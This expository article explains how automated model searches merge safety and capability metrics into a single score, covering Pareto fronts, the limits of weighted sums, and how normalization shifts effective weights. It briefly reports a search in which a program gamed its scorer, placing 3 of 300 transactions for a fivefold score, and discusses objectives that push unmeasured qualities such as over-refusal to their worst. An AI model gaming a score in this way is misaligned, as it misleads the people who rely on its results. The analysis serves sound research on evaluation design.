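# How combining safety and capability metrics into one score steers automated search

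## How an automated search uses a score

In machine learning, automated search means that a program tries many ways of building a model and keeps the ones that score best. Engineers have long used it to tune numerical settings such as the learning rate. Language models have widened what can be searched, because they can propose things that earlier programs could not, such as the code that rewards a simulated robot for spinning a pen, the mixture of data for a chatbot's last stage of training, or all of post-training, the series of steps that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A person sets the goal and the budget, and the program runs the experiments. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), for example, a team of language-model agents had ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small model at a given task.

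A search must rank results to keep the best one, which is simple only when there is one measurement. Language model developers use many. Some measure capability, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves, and others measure safety, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. The two can conflict, because a model that refuses every request is hard to misuse but also useless. Developers commonly merge the measurements into one number, the *combined score*, and rank by that. Someone must choose the weight and scale of each measurement and the rule for combining them, and these choices help determine which model the search returns.

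### One round of the loop

A *candidate* is anything the search can select. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a well-known search, the candidates are reward functions, which are short programs that compute how well a learning robot is doing at each moment. One round works as follows.

1. Propose. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
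2. Train. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, trains a separate controller on each reward function.
3. Measure. The simulator records what each controller achieves.
4. Score. A fitness function, the same for every candidate, turns each controller's performance into one number.
5. Keep the best. The reward function with the highest number survives.
6. Propose again. The survivor goes back into GPT-4's prompt with a summary of how its training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations on it.

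Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, which comes to 400 reward functions for each environment.

The aim fits in one line, which *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) gives as

r* = argmax F(L(r)), over all candidate reward functions r.

Here L is the learning algorithm that trains an agent on r, F is the fitness function that scores the trained agent, and r* is the reward function whose agent gets the highest score. Because F scores the agent, not the text of r, an elegant reward function still scores poorly if the agent trained on it performs poorly. The same formula describes searches such as *TrainExplorer* if r is replaced with a training recipe. *TrainExplorer* returns the highest-scoring model among those it had time to evaluate.

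### What passes from one round to the next

When the candidate is a reward function, the search keeps only its code after each round and discards the controllers. Ma and colleagues did five new training runs with each final reward function before reporting how well it worked.

A *training recipe* is the full set of choices behind a training run. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) divide it into data sources, data processing, the mixture across subject areas and the training settings. A new recipe usually copies much of an older one. *TrainExplorer* changes one component per round and keeps the rest, so that its agents can trace a change in score to its cause. The trained model need not carry over from one round to the next. In *MM-DataLoop* (2026), a search over training data for a small multimodal model, each of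 the 34 rounds started from the same base model.

A *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model at one point in training, carries far more from one round to the next than a recipe does. *ECG-RSI* (2026) describes a system for learning to read electrocardiograms that trains several branches from one parent checkpoint, compares them on a fixed development set, and makes the best qualifying branch the parent of the next round. Whatever that branch learned, wanted or not, stays in its parameters until later training removes it. If a dataset turns out to be a mistake, a recipe search can remove it and retrain, but a checkpoint search has to return to an earlier checkpoint and lose the rounds in between.

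### Two places where metrics merge

A search can combine several measurements into a *training reward*, which shapes one model while it learns, or into a *selection score*, which the search uses to choose among finished models. Both are often weighted sums, and a search can use both.

In an example from Ma and colleagues' paper, GPT-4's first reward function for turning an object in a robot hand added a term for the object's rotation to a term for its distance from the fingertips. A later version computed 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × a penalty on spinning speed. GPT-4 chose those weights and could change them in any later round. Edits to the reward could not change the fitness function, which for the two-handed manipulation tasks recorded only whether the robot succeeded.

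A good training reward may include things that the selection score ignores. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, placed a simulated creature in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking itself added no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04, and some rewards produced creatures that were seldom thirsty but still gained little fitness.

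A weight in a training reward is a tool for shaping the model, and its best value depends on how the learner responds to it. A developer who cares a great deal about safety might get the safest model from a modest safety weight, or might need a very large one. A weight in the selection score instead represents how much of one quality the developer will give up for another.

The training reward for a language model often comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare responses and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments by giving each response a number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward responses that get high numbers. A developer may train one reward model on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. Standard reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response,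 so the two numbers have to be combined for every response during training. A selection score combines test results instead, once for each finished model. Within one round, a badly balanced selection score can only lead the search to pick the wrong existing model, while a badly balanced training reward changes the model itself.

### Comparing candidates on two metrics

A *metric* is a measurement that gives every candidate a number. Lower is better for some metrics, such as *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests or attacks that obtain a harmful answer) and the rate of *over-refusal* (refusing harmless requests). Developers have to reverse these metrics before adding them to accuracy, for which higher is better. The made-up candidates below have scores out of 100 on two metrics, and higher is better on both.

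| Candidate | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 66 |
| C | 60 | 90 |
| D | 70 | 60 |

Comparing B with D requires no weights, because B scores 5 points higher on capability and 6 points higher on safety. Nobody who cares only about these two metrics has a reason to choose D. Candidate x *Pareto dominates* candidate y if x is no worse on every metric and better on at least one. In symbols, fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every metric i, and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one metric j. Emmerich and Deutz (2018) point out in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* that this comparison adds no information about preferences.

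Dominance cannot rank A, B and C against each other. Moving from A to B loses 15 points of capability and gains 16 of safety, and moving from B to C loses another 15 and gains 24. D is ruled out because B dominates it, even though A and C do not (A is less safe than D, and C is less capable). The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the *Pareto front*, which in this table is A, B and C. Choosing among them requires a preference about how much capability to give up for safety.

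A *scalarization* is any rule that turns several metrics into one number and so supplies that preference. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish people who state their preferences before the search from people who ask for the whole front first and choose after seeing the trade-offs. Developers have reason to decide beforehand when a loop runs without supervision and must return one model. They also have a technical reason, because most search methods that evolve a population of candidates require a single quality value (Jakob and Blume, 2014, *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*).

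The most familiar scalarization is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each metric by a fixed weight and adds the results:

S = w₁ × capability + w₂ × safety.

The weights are positive and, by convention, add up to 1. Which of A, B and C comes first depends on them.

Raw metrics are rarely on the same scale, so *normalization* rescales them to let people compare or add them. For a metric to maximize, Jakob and Blume give the formula (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). If candidates solve between 40 and 60 percent of a set of problems, one that solves 55 percent gets 0.75. Somebody has to choose the minimum and maximum, and that choice also affects the ranking.

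In a weighted sum, a gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another. This is called *compensation*, and it can hide large losses. Liu and colleagues report an example, although it involves only capability tests. Their aggregate averages three subject areas with two benchmarks in each. In one comparison, the model from their own method beat a rival method's model by 45.3 to 45.1, even though it correctly answered only 16.1 percent of the questions in GPQA, a difficult four-option science test, while the rival answered 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. Better results in mathematics and on a health benchmark made up for the low GPQA score. One of the mathematics tests has 30 problems, each worth about 0.56 points of the aggregate, so one more wrong answer from the winning model would have reversed the order.

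A *gate* limits compensation by setting a pass/fail threshold that a candidate must meet before the search ranks it. A safety gate of 60 would remove A regardless of its capability, and D would just pass. Jakob and Blume treat such thresholds as constraints and expect that specialists will often find it easier to set a lower bound on a quantity they know than to choose an abstract weight.

### Why repetition matters

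A poor choice of weights can do more harm in an iterated search than in one that trains a fixed list of candidates and stops. With a fixed list, anyone who has the measurements can rank the candidates again using different weights. In an iterated search, if A wins the first round and becomes the only parent, the second round consists of variations on A. The descendants that C might have had never exist, so no later change of weights can select them.

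Many searches keep several parents and favour those with high scores. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew parents from the top 20 percent of the pool, with chances proportional to score. Even without that cut-off, choosing parents in proportion to score makes small differences compound. If two equally large families of candidates score 75 and 70, and each round replaces the pool with children that score exactly as their parents did, the ratio between the families' sizes grows by a factor of 75/70 per round. After ten rounds, the higher-scoring family is about twice as large as the other. If a different safety weight swapped the two scores, the other family would gain the same lead. Real children differ from their parents, so the arithmetic only illustrates the tendency.

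How close children stay to their parents depends on the proposer. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning and equation discovery. The models that optimized best made frequent small improvements and narrowed the search around high-scoring candidates, while weaker ones drifted. None of the tasks involved training a model, but if the pattern holds for training, better proposers will make the choice of parents more important. *TrainExplorer* reports a related tendency in post-training, where Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a strategy switch rate of 9.5 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for the system designed to explore. This tendency to keep the same strategy comes from the agent, not the score, but it would help any early preference persist.

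Selection also spreads programs that exploit mistakes in the score. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged searches in which a language model repeatedly edited programs. On a scheduling task, the top program scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions, which the scorer accepted. In the worst run on that task, over a third of all candidates got the same score as this exploit.

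The same study gives a reason not to overstate the role of inheritance. Oved and colleagues compared these evolutionary searches with independent sampling, which has no parents, and gave both the same number of tokens, the word fragments used to price language models' work. Evolution won by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, and by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on one geometry problem. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so these margins are lower bounds. Where fresh proposals do almost as well as edited survivors, the score matters mainly for the final choice. This may apply less to searches over training runs, which, unlike programs, are expensive to sample in their thousands.

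Designers can also make the search less dependent on the score. *EvoNav* (2026), a search for robot-navigation rewards, gives its language model several separate metrics for each candidate, so the model can work on a weakness that a single number would hide. *RF-Agent* (2026) draws on its best reward functions in proportion to their scores but also prompts for some that differ in structure from earlier ones. In one search, Liu and colleagues use a method based on the Pareto front to pick the next recipe to train and an equal-weight average to pick the final checkpoint.

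### What different kinds of evidence can show

Algebra shows which candidate wins for any given set of scores and weights, but not how real candidates' scores are distributed. Experiments that vary a safety weight or a normalization method during training can establish cause and effect, but they change the training reward, and a few training runs are not a search. Studies of automated searches cover the whole search loop, but separating the effect of the score from luck would require running the same search repeatedly with each of two combined scores, keeping everything else equal, and paying for all the training.

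An easier test is to change the weights in a published table of model results and see whether the order changes. But the table contains a fixed set of models, so this test misses any that an iterated search would have built under a different score. Developers have also described the rules they apply to models that people use, but these descriptions don't show which model another rule would have chosen.

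## What a weighted sum can and cannot select

A weighted sum with positive weights always picks a candidate on the Pareto front. The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose that x has the highest weighted sum of all the candidates, and that some candidate y dominates x.
2. Since y is no worse than x on any metric and every weight is positive, each term in y's sum is at least as large as the matching term in x's. On at least one metric y is better, so at least one of its terms is larger.
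3. The sum for y is therefore higher than the sum for x. But x had the highest sum, so no such y exists.

The guarantee covers only candidates the search has measured, and it requires every weight to be above zero. If some weights are zero, the guarantee weakens to saying that no candidate beats the winner on every metric at once (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*). For example, with a safety weight of zero, a model that scores 90 on capability and 20 on safety ties with one that scores 90 and 50, so the search could return either.

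The converse does not hold, because some candidates on the front do not win under any choice of weights. A candidate that wins under some choice of weights is called a *supported candidate*. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, described it as well known that varying the weights yields points from every part of the front only if the front is convex, and they gave a geometric argument for why. When higher is better on both metrics, a convex front bulges toward high scores and has no dents.

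The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) states as a theorem that a weighted sum can select any point on a convex front with some choice of positive weights, except points where the trade-off between metrics becomes infinitely steep. On a front that curves inward, a weighted sum finds only the two ends. The book's example is a rectangle that should enclose as much area as possible with as little fencing as possible. Every square is on the front, because no other rectangle with the same perimeter encloses as much area. With equal weights on area and fencing, a square with side x scores 0.5x² − 2x, which is lowest at x = 2 and rises in both directions. If sides can range from 0 to 5, the weighted sum selects the largest square, and no other weights would make it select one with a side of 2 or 3.

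### A compromise that never wins

The same happens with the made-up candidates A, B and C, which are all on the front. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on capability.

| Candidate | Capability | Safety | Weighted sum | w = 0.20 | w = 0.42 | w = 0.44 | w = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 90 − 40w | 82.0 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| B | 75 | 66 | 75 − 9w | 73.2 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
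| C | 60 | 90 | 60 + 30w | 66.0 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 81.0 |

A and C tie when 90 − 40w = 60 + 30w, which gives w = 3/7, or about 0.43. A scores higher than C below that weight and lower above it. B beats A only if w is above 15/31 (about 0.48), and beats C only if w is below 5/13 (about 0.38). No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never has the highest score.

The midpoint of the straight line from A to C has capability 75 and safety 70. B has the same capability but a safety score of only 66, so it lies below the line. Whatever the weights, the midpoint's score is the average of A's and C's, so at least one of them scores as high as the midpoint. If safety has any weight, the midpoint outscores B, and so does that candidate. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves more generally, for separate candidates as well as smooth curves, that no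 weights can select a point on the front if a weighted average of other points on the front dominates it.

A small change in weight can therefore cause a large jump in the result. Moving w from 0.42 to 0.44 replaces model A, which scores 90 and 50, with one that scores 60 and 90, while moving it from 0.05 to 0.42 leaves A selected. A team that tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would get A every time and might conclude that the weight hardly matters.

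A weighted sum also cannot select some compromises, whatever the weights. A developer who gets A and finds it too unsafe may raise the safety weight, get C, and find it too weak. No weight in between will select B, but other rules can. For example, requiring a safety score of at least 60 and then ranking by capability selects B.

Even supported candidates can be hard to find. If B had a safety score of 72, it would lie just above the line from A to C and would win only for values of w between about 0.405 and 0.455, so testing weights in steps of 0.1 would miss it. Das and Dennis explain why evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced points, even on a convex front. Each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope, so a nearly straight stretch of the front corresponds to a very narrow range of weights.

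On a perfectly straight front, the candidates between the two ends can be selected at only one weighting. If each extra point of safety lowers capability by exactly one point, any safety weight below one half selects the most capable candidate, any weight above it selects the safest, and at exactly one half all candidates tie. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) uses such a front to show that, if each weight returns one solution, all possible weights together reach at most three points. A straight front counts as convex, so convexity ensures that each candidate wins or ties under some weights, but a search still has to break the ties.

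B cannot win with its measured scores, but at w = 3/7 it trails the winners by only 1.7 points. An error that raised its safety score by a little over 4 points would put it first. Measurement noise can therefore select an option that could not win on exact scores, but it is not a reliable way to find a good compromise.

### How often weights miss part of the front

The algebra alone doesn't show how common dents are. In *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011) studied a simple random case, with n points placed independently and uniformly on a unit square and two criteria to minimize. As n grows, the expected number of points on the front is ln n plus a bounded amount. The expected number that linear weights can reach is between (1/2) ln n and (5/6) ln n, again up to a bounded amount. Weights can therefore reach between half and five sixths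 of the front on average, and in the researchers' experiments the share was close to 0.7. For 1,000 candidates, this suggests a front of about seven, of which weights can select about five.

The proof uses a picture much like the one for B. For a point (x, y) on the front, the rectangle between it and the origin must be empty, because lower is better here. A straight line through the point that meets the axes at 2x and 2y cuts off two triangles, one on each side of the rectangle, each with an area of xy/2. If both triangles contain other points, a mixture of those points beats (x, y) and no weights can select it. If both are empty, some weights select it. The probabilities of these two events give the upper and lower bounds.

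Real candidates don't satisfy the assumptions. Capability and safety scores may rise and fall together, candidates in a search descend from one another, and a search may produce only a few dozen models, far from the large-n limit. Independence may matter less than the other assumptions. Hsiao and colleagues also simulated pairs of random points, scoring each pair by the horizontal and vertical distances between its points, so pairs that shared a point were not independent. From a million to a billion pairs, the number of unreachable points on the front still grew as 0.314 ln n.

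In the uniform square, the dents come from chance alone. The region of possible scores can also curve inward, and another theorem by Hsiao and colleagues covers that case. With enough samples, no weights can select any front point near the inward curve. For two criteria, the number of such points grows with the square root of n, so more sampling adds more candidates that weights cannot select.

A trade-off front can be dented or broken because it consists of pieces of several local fronts. De Weer and colleagues found this in programs that design load-bearing structures, where measures such as volume, stiffness and stress trade off against each other. In a follow-up, *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (De Weer and Deckers, 2026), the separate curves correspond to designs with different numbers of holes. Two training methods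 could have a similar effect on language models. If one gives the better trade-offs at high capability and the other at high safety, the combined front has a dent where their curves cross, even if each curve bulges outward.

De Weer and Deckers also note that the limit applies only to solutions with the highest weighted sum overall, so an optimizer that stops at a local optimum can end up in a dent. Neural network training is not generally guaranteed to reach a global optimum, so training on a weighted reward might produce a model like B. If the search then used the same weights to score models, it would reject that model in favour of A or C.

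### Mixing candidates

A good reply to the complaint about B is that a developer who can use both A and C doesn't need B. If a coin toss decides which of the two answers each request, the average capability is 75 and the average safety is 70, so the pair is as capable as B and safer.

The same method removes every dent, because if candidates can be mixed in any proportions, the set of achievable averages contains the straight line between any two of its points and is therefore convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes this for neural networks. A randomized network that uses one network with probability t and another with probability 1 − t has an expected loss of t times the first loss plus 1 − t times the second. Each point on the edge of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that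 line gives the weights.

Idealized reinforcement learning already allows such mixing. A language model's *policy* is the probability it assigns to each possible response. Choosing between two policies at random is itself a policy, and its average reward is the average of theirs. If the learner could represent any policy and always found the best one, dents in the front would not be an obstacle, but ties still would be. At w = 3/7, A, C and all mixtures of them score 72.9, so the weights alone don't determine how much of each to use.

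The objection is stronger when a search must return one finished checkpoint. A developer could run two models side by side, but would have to store and serve both, and an average can hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same harmful request, and a new coin toss picks the model each time. An attacker who repeats a request ten times has about a 99.9 percent chance of reaching A at least once. Against such an attacker, the mixture is no safer than A, which resists only 50 percent of requests, compared with 66 percent for B. Assigning each user to one model permanently would prevent this, but would leave half the users with A.

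### Limited model capacity

A single network may also be too small to reproduce a mixture of two others. Hu and colleagues analysed this problem in a simple linear model that learns k tasks through a shared hidden layer of width q. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the tasks' squared prediction errors.

If q is at least k, the network can do its best on every task at the same time. The front is then a single point, and every choice of positive weights leads to it. Hu and colleagues note that this also holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough.

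If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for capacity. For q = 1 and q = k − 1, Hu and colleagues show that the set of achievable results is a union of 2^(k − 1) curved surfaces. With three tasks and q = 1, the surfaces can meet in a valley, and the point where they meet may be the most balanced result on the front. No weights can select that point, because for any weights, moving away from it along at least one of the surfaces improves the weighted sum.

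For q = 1, weights can reach the whole front if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under some technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. Two tasks always satisfy it, because flipping one sign is enough. In this model, weights can therefore miss part of the front only when there are three or more tasks. If the best predictions point in random directions, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks quickly as more tasks are added.

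Hu and colleagues tested the theory on data from robot arms, with three torques to predict and q = 1. They fitted 100,000 models with randomly chosen task weights. The results clustered near the corners of the front, where a model does well on one or two tasks, and much of the centre was empty. Two algorithms designed to handle several objectives found balanced solutions in the centre.

The theory covers linear models with shared inputs and two extreme widths, a setting very different from language model training. Hu and colleagues also cite several experiments on modern networks in which carefully tuned weighted sums matched or beat the specialized algorithms. They do not dispute those results and say a new theory is needed to explain them. Even when a weighted sum cannot reach some points on a front, the best candidate it can select may not be much worse in practice.

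### Weights as exchange rates

The weight sets an exchange rate between capability and safety. If the score is (1 − w) × capability + w × safety, a candidate can lose w/(1 − w) points of capability for each point of safety it gains and keep the same score. At w = 0.2 the rate is 0.25, and at w = 0.5 it is 1. At w = 3/7, where A and C tie, the rate is 0.75, because C has 30 fewer points of capability than A and 40 more points of safety. Asking a team whether it would give up three points of capability for four of safety is more informative than asking whether 0.43 is the right weight.

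Exchange rates also explain why a weighted sum never selects B. Moving from A to B loses about 0.94 points of capability per point of safety gained, and moving from B to C loses about 0.63. A developer with a fixed exchange rate who accepts the first step will always accept the second, because it loses less capability for each point of safety.

A developer could still reasonably prefer B. They might regard a safety score below 65 as unacceptable and care much less about improvements beyond that. They would then give up more capability for a point of safety below 65 than for a point above it. In a weighted sum, this exchange rate is constant, so going from 50 to 51 in safety is worth as much as going from 98 to 99. The rate also depends on the units, so rescaling a metric changes it even if the weights stay the same.

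A metric that the score omits has a weight of zero. If a score includes capability and attack success rate but not over-refusal, a model that refuses twice as many harmless requests as another still ranks higher if its capability is 0.1 points higher and its attack success rate is the same. Whether the search finds many such models depends on how the metrics are related. An omitted quality may improve along with the measured ones, for instance if better reasoning helps a model tell harmless requests from harmful ones. It gets worse when improving the measured qualities requires giving some of it up.

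### What happens to an omitted metric

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how bad the second case can get. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L.

- The person's true utility, U, rises with every attribute.
- All attributes draw on limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute.
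- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The machine's objective rises with every attribute it mentions, and the machine keeps improving the objective until it approaches the highest possible value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute not in the machine's objective is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score. Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is.

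The main theorem assumes that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below that level, provided that the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The result holds whatever algorithm the machine uses and whichever J attributes the objective mentions. Without the boundedness condition, the loss is not guaranteed for every incomplete objective.

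The condition depends mainly on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls toward zero as its attribute grows, provided two assumptions are met. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed per unit of increase in an attribute must never fall below some positive level. The first units of a mentioned attribute may then be worth more than what they displace, but later units are not.

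Their example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers optimize only the first two. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In a simulation that starts with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens for every other pair of attributes. Under the constraint, the best allocation gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing only revenue and engagement quality sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

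The loss in the example is about 30 percent of the best possible utility, whereas the loss in the theorem is unlimited. Benchmark scores are also limited, since the share of harmless requests that a model answers cannot fall below zero. The first theorem is more relevant to such a metric, because it shows that complete optimization drives the metric to its minimum if it competes with the metrics in the score. Few searches come close to complete optimization, and one that stops after a few dozen candidates may still be in the early phase, where an incomplete score does more good than harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among those that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risk from misspecified objectives.

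Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can prevent the loss. One is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its current value, so that any gain in the objective is also a gain in true utility. For a model search, the nearest equivalent is to reject any candidate that gets worse on a list of metrics outside the score, but this protects only qualities that someone has thought to measure.

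The other change is to revise the objective as the world changes. If the machine wastes no resources, an objective that covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivities guarantees an improvement as long as the machine stays close enough to the current state. Before it moves too far, the person can choose new attributes and continue. If the machine might waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch it off at once. In a search that builds each checkpoint on the last, a developer would have to review the score every few rounds and keep earlier checkpoints in case a neglected metric had already fallen too far.

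## How normalization sets the real weights

The weights in a weighted sum set how many points of capability one point of safety is worth. Safety's effect on the ranking also depends on how much the candidates' safety scores differ. If every candidate has the same safety score, safety cannot change their order, even with a weight of 0.99. Normalization changes the differences between scores, so it changes each metric's influence even when the weights stay the same.

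### Each metric's share of the variance

Influence has a simple measure. Write the combined score as y = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ. The variance of y, its average squared distance from the mean, is the covariance of y with itself. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

var(y) = cov(y, y) = w₁ cov(x₁, y) + … + wₖ cov(xₖ, y).

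Dividing by var(y) gives each metric's share:

eᵢ = wᵢ cov(xᵢ, y) / var(y).

The shares add up to 1. Stanley and Wang introduced them as *effective weights* in 1968, in research on psychological tests. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) discusses them for indices that rank countries and universities.

If the metrics are uncorrelated, metric i contributes wᵢ² × var(xᵢ) to the variance of the combined score. Suppose a search weights capability and safety at 0.5 each, and the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points on capability and 20 on safety. Capability contributes 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and safety contributes 0.25 × 400 = 100, so safety accounts for about 98 percent of the variance. Equal shares would require weights of about 0.87 on capability and 0.13 on safety.

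The imbalance reverses when a safety test is so easy that almost every model gets nearly full marks. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on safety and 8 on capability, equal weights make safety responsible for only 0.4 percent of the combined score's variance. Raising its weight to 0.9 increases its share to only 24 percent. Safety's small share does no harm if the candidates really are equally safe. But if a harder test would separate them, the search is choosing almost entirely on capability, despite the weight given to safety.

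Correlations between metrics also change their effective weights. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, all with the same variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either, the effective weights are 23 percent for publications and 39 percent for each of the others. One safety test averaged with two similar capability benchmarks would lose influence in the same way. The OECD's 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* calls this double counting. It also notes that equal weights on individual tests favour whichever group has the most tests. In an equal average of five capability tests and one safety test, safety has a weight of one sixth.

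An effective weight can be negative. For the earlier candidates A (90 on capability, 50 on safety), B (75, 66), C (60, 90) and D (70, 60), equal weights give safety a share of 149 percent and capability a share of −49 percent. Capability's share is negative because candidates with higher combined scores tend to be less capable in this group, although an extra point of capability still raises any candidate's score.

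Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number cannot be a portion of variance. They prefer to measure the fraction by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if one variable were held fixed. When the variable and the index are linearly related, this fraction equals their squared correlation. In the Sustainable Society Index, for example, they found that fixing one component would cut the variance by 67 percent, while fixing another with the same weight of 2/7 would cut it by only 9 percent.

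They also found a case where the weights hardly mattered. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11 percent and income per person 33 percent, yet fixing either would cut the index's variance by a little over 80 percent. The components were so strongly correlated that each ranked countries in roughly the same order, which made the weights "little more than cosmetic". Weights would also matter little in a model search where safety and capability improve together.

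Changing the weights does not always correct a mismatch between a component's stated and actual importance. For five indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component its stated importance. In four of them, at least one weight would have to be negative.

A search also differs from a country index because it keeps only the top-ranked candidates. Ten failed runs with safety scores near zero would give safety a large share of the variance even if all the candidates that could plausibly win were equally safe. The share is more informative when a developer calculates it for only those candidates.

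### Four ways to rescale a metric

The table gives four common formulas for rescaling a metric where higher is better. The last column shows which of A, B, C and D wins when both rescaled metrics have a weight of 0.5. C wins when the scores are unscaled.

| Scaling | Formula | What sets the scale | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | The best and worst candidates | A and C tie |
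| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | All candidates, especially extreme ones | A |
| Rank | Share of candidates that x beats | The order and number of candidates | B |
| Baseline-relative | (x − b) / b, where b is the baseline's score | The baseline (here D) | C |

Min-max, z-score and baseline-relative scaling all subtract one constant from a metric and divide by another. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score does not affect their order, and dividing a metric by s is the same as dividing its weight by s. These methods therefore only change the weights on the raw scores, so none of them can select B. Capability has a range of 30 points here and safety a range of 40, so equal weights after min-max scaling are equivalent to raw weights of 4/7 on capability and 3/7 on safety, at which A and C tie. Equal weights after z-scoring are equivalent to a raw safety weight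 of 0.424, just below the tie, so A wins. Ranking can select B because it changes the gaps between candidates unevenly.

**Min-max** scaling sets each metric's range using only the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates, so it can magnify trivial differences. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts and all candidates score between 98.0 and 98.4 percent. A difference of four prompts then spans the whole scale from 0 to 1. If capability ranges from 40 to 60 percent and the two metrics have equal weights, one safety prompt counts as much as 5 points of capability. Noise in a test that barely affected the raw score can now change the ranking.

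In *The Token Efficiency Index*, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) measure how efficiently organizations use AI models. The baseline version of their index uses min-max scaling with equal weights. When a metric is the same for every organization, they give each one a scaled value of 0.5, which avoids dividing by zero and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if one candidate scores 97.9 on a test and all the others score 98, min-max scaling gives that candidate 0 and the others 1.

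In *COPA*, Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) reanalysed a published table of classification methods tested on four image collections. HGP had a higher average accuracy than Mixup, 66.9 to 66.6, but after min-max scaling Mixup led by 71.5 to 64.1. Accuracies on one collection covered only 3 points, so scaling turned Mixup's 1-point lead there into 33 points, while HGP's 2.6-point lead on a collection with an 18-point range became 14. The raw average gives more weight to collections where methods differ widely, and the scaled average gives the narrowest range the same weight as the widest.

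**Z-scores** use every candidate, so a single outlier affects the scale less, but it still shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. Paruolo and colleagues expect them to work less well when a distribution is very skewed or has a long tail. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses this kind of scaling to score each response relative to other responses to the same prompt.

**Baseline-relative** scaling does not depend on the other candidates, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to zero. It also depends on how the developer defines the metric. If a model's attack success rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, that is a 50 percent improvement. Measured as the share of attacks resisted, the same change is a rise from 98 to 99 percent, an improvement of about 1 percent. Min-max and z-score scaling give the same result for both definitions.

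Javaloy and colleagues found this instability in an earlier comparison of 14 training methods on five tasks. The baseline's error on one task was almost zero, so small differences became enormous relative changes. As a result, the average over all five tasks ranked the methods exactly as that one task did. The researchers who ran the comparison had noticed the problem and reported that task separately.

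### How a broken run can decide the winner

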